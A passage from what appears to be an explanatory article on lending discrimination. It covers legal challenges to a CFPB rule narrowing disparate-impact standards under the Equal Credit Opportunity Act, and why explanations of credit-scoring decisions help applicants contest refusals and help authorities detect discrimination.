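Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued in Washington in May, and Rouzer (2026) announced a second case in Massachusetts on 29 October in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig writes in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that it is unclear whether courts will accept the Bureau's reading. The rule does not change the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under that Act in 2015.

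If the Bureau's reading prevails, the east–west lender's 60-point gap will not by itself violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A claimant would have to show that the lender intentionally chose district as a stand-in for group. For other lenders, the main question would be whether the model uses the protected attribute. A zero share for group would then look like a better defence than it does now, although it would prove no more.

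### Why applicants still need explanations

People cannot contest a decision if they don't know what it was based on. If an explanation attributes a large share of the decision to a debt the applicant has already repaid, she can have the record corrected and ask for a new decision, even if the share isn't exactly right. The Austrian Social Ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) notes that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action. BEUC wants a two-step procedure in which a consumer first requests an explanation and then complains to the supervising authority if the explanation suggests a breach.

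An explanation can also prompt an investigation of discrimination. If several applicants learn that they were refused mainly because of their district, an equality body has grounds to ask for approval rates by district and group. Such leads are often worth following, judging by the resampling tests in the same credit study.

BEUC also expects explanations to help consumers detect discrimination, and an explanation can do so when it names a suspicious factor. But an applicant whose explanation mentions only income and debt has no reason to conclude that the lender treated her fairly, and an authority that receives her complaint should still compare the approval rates.
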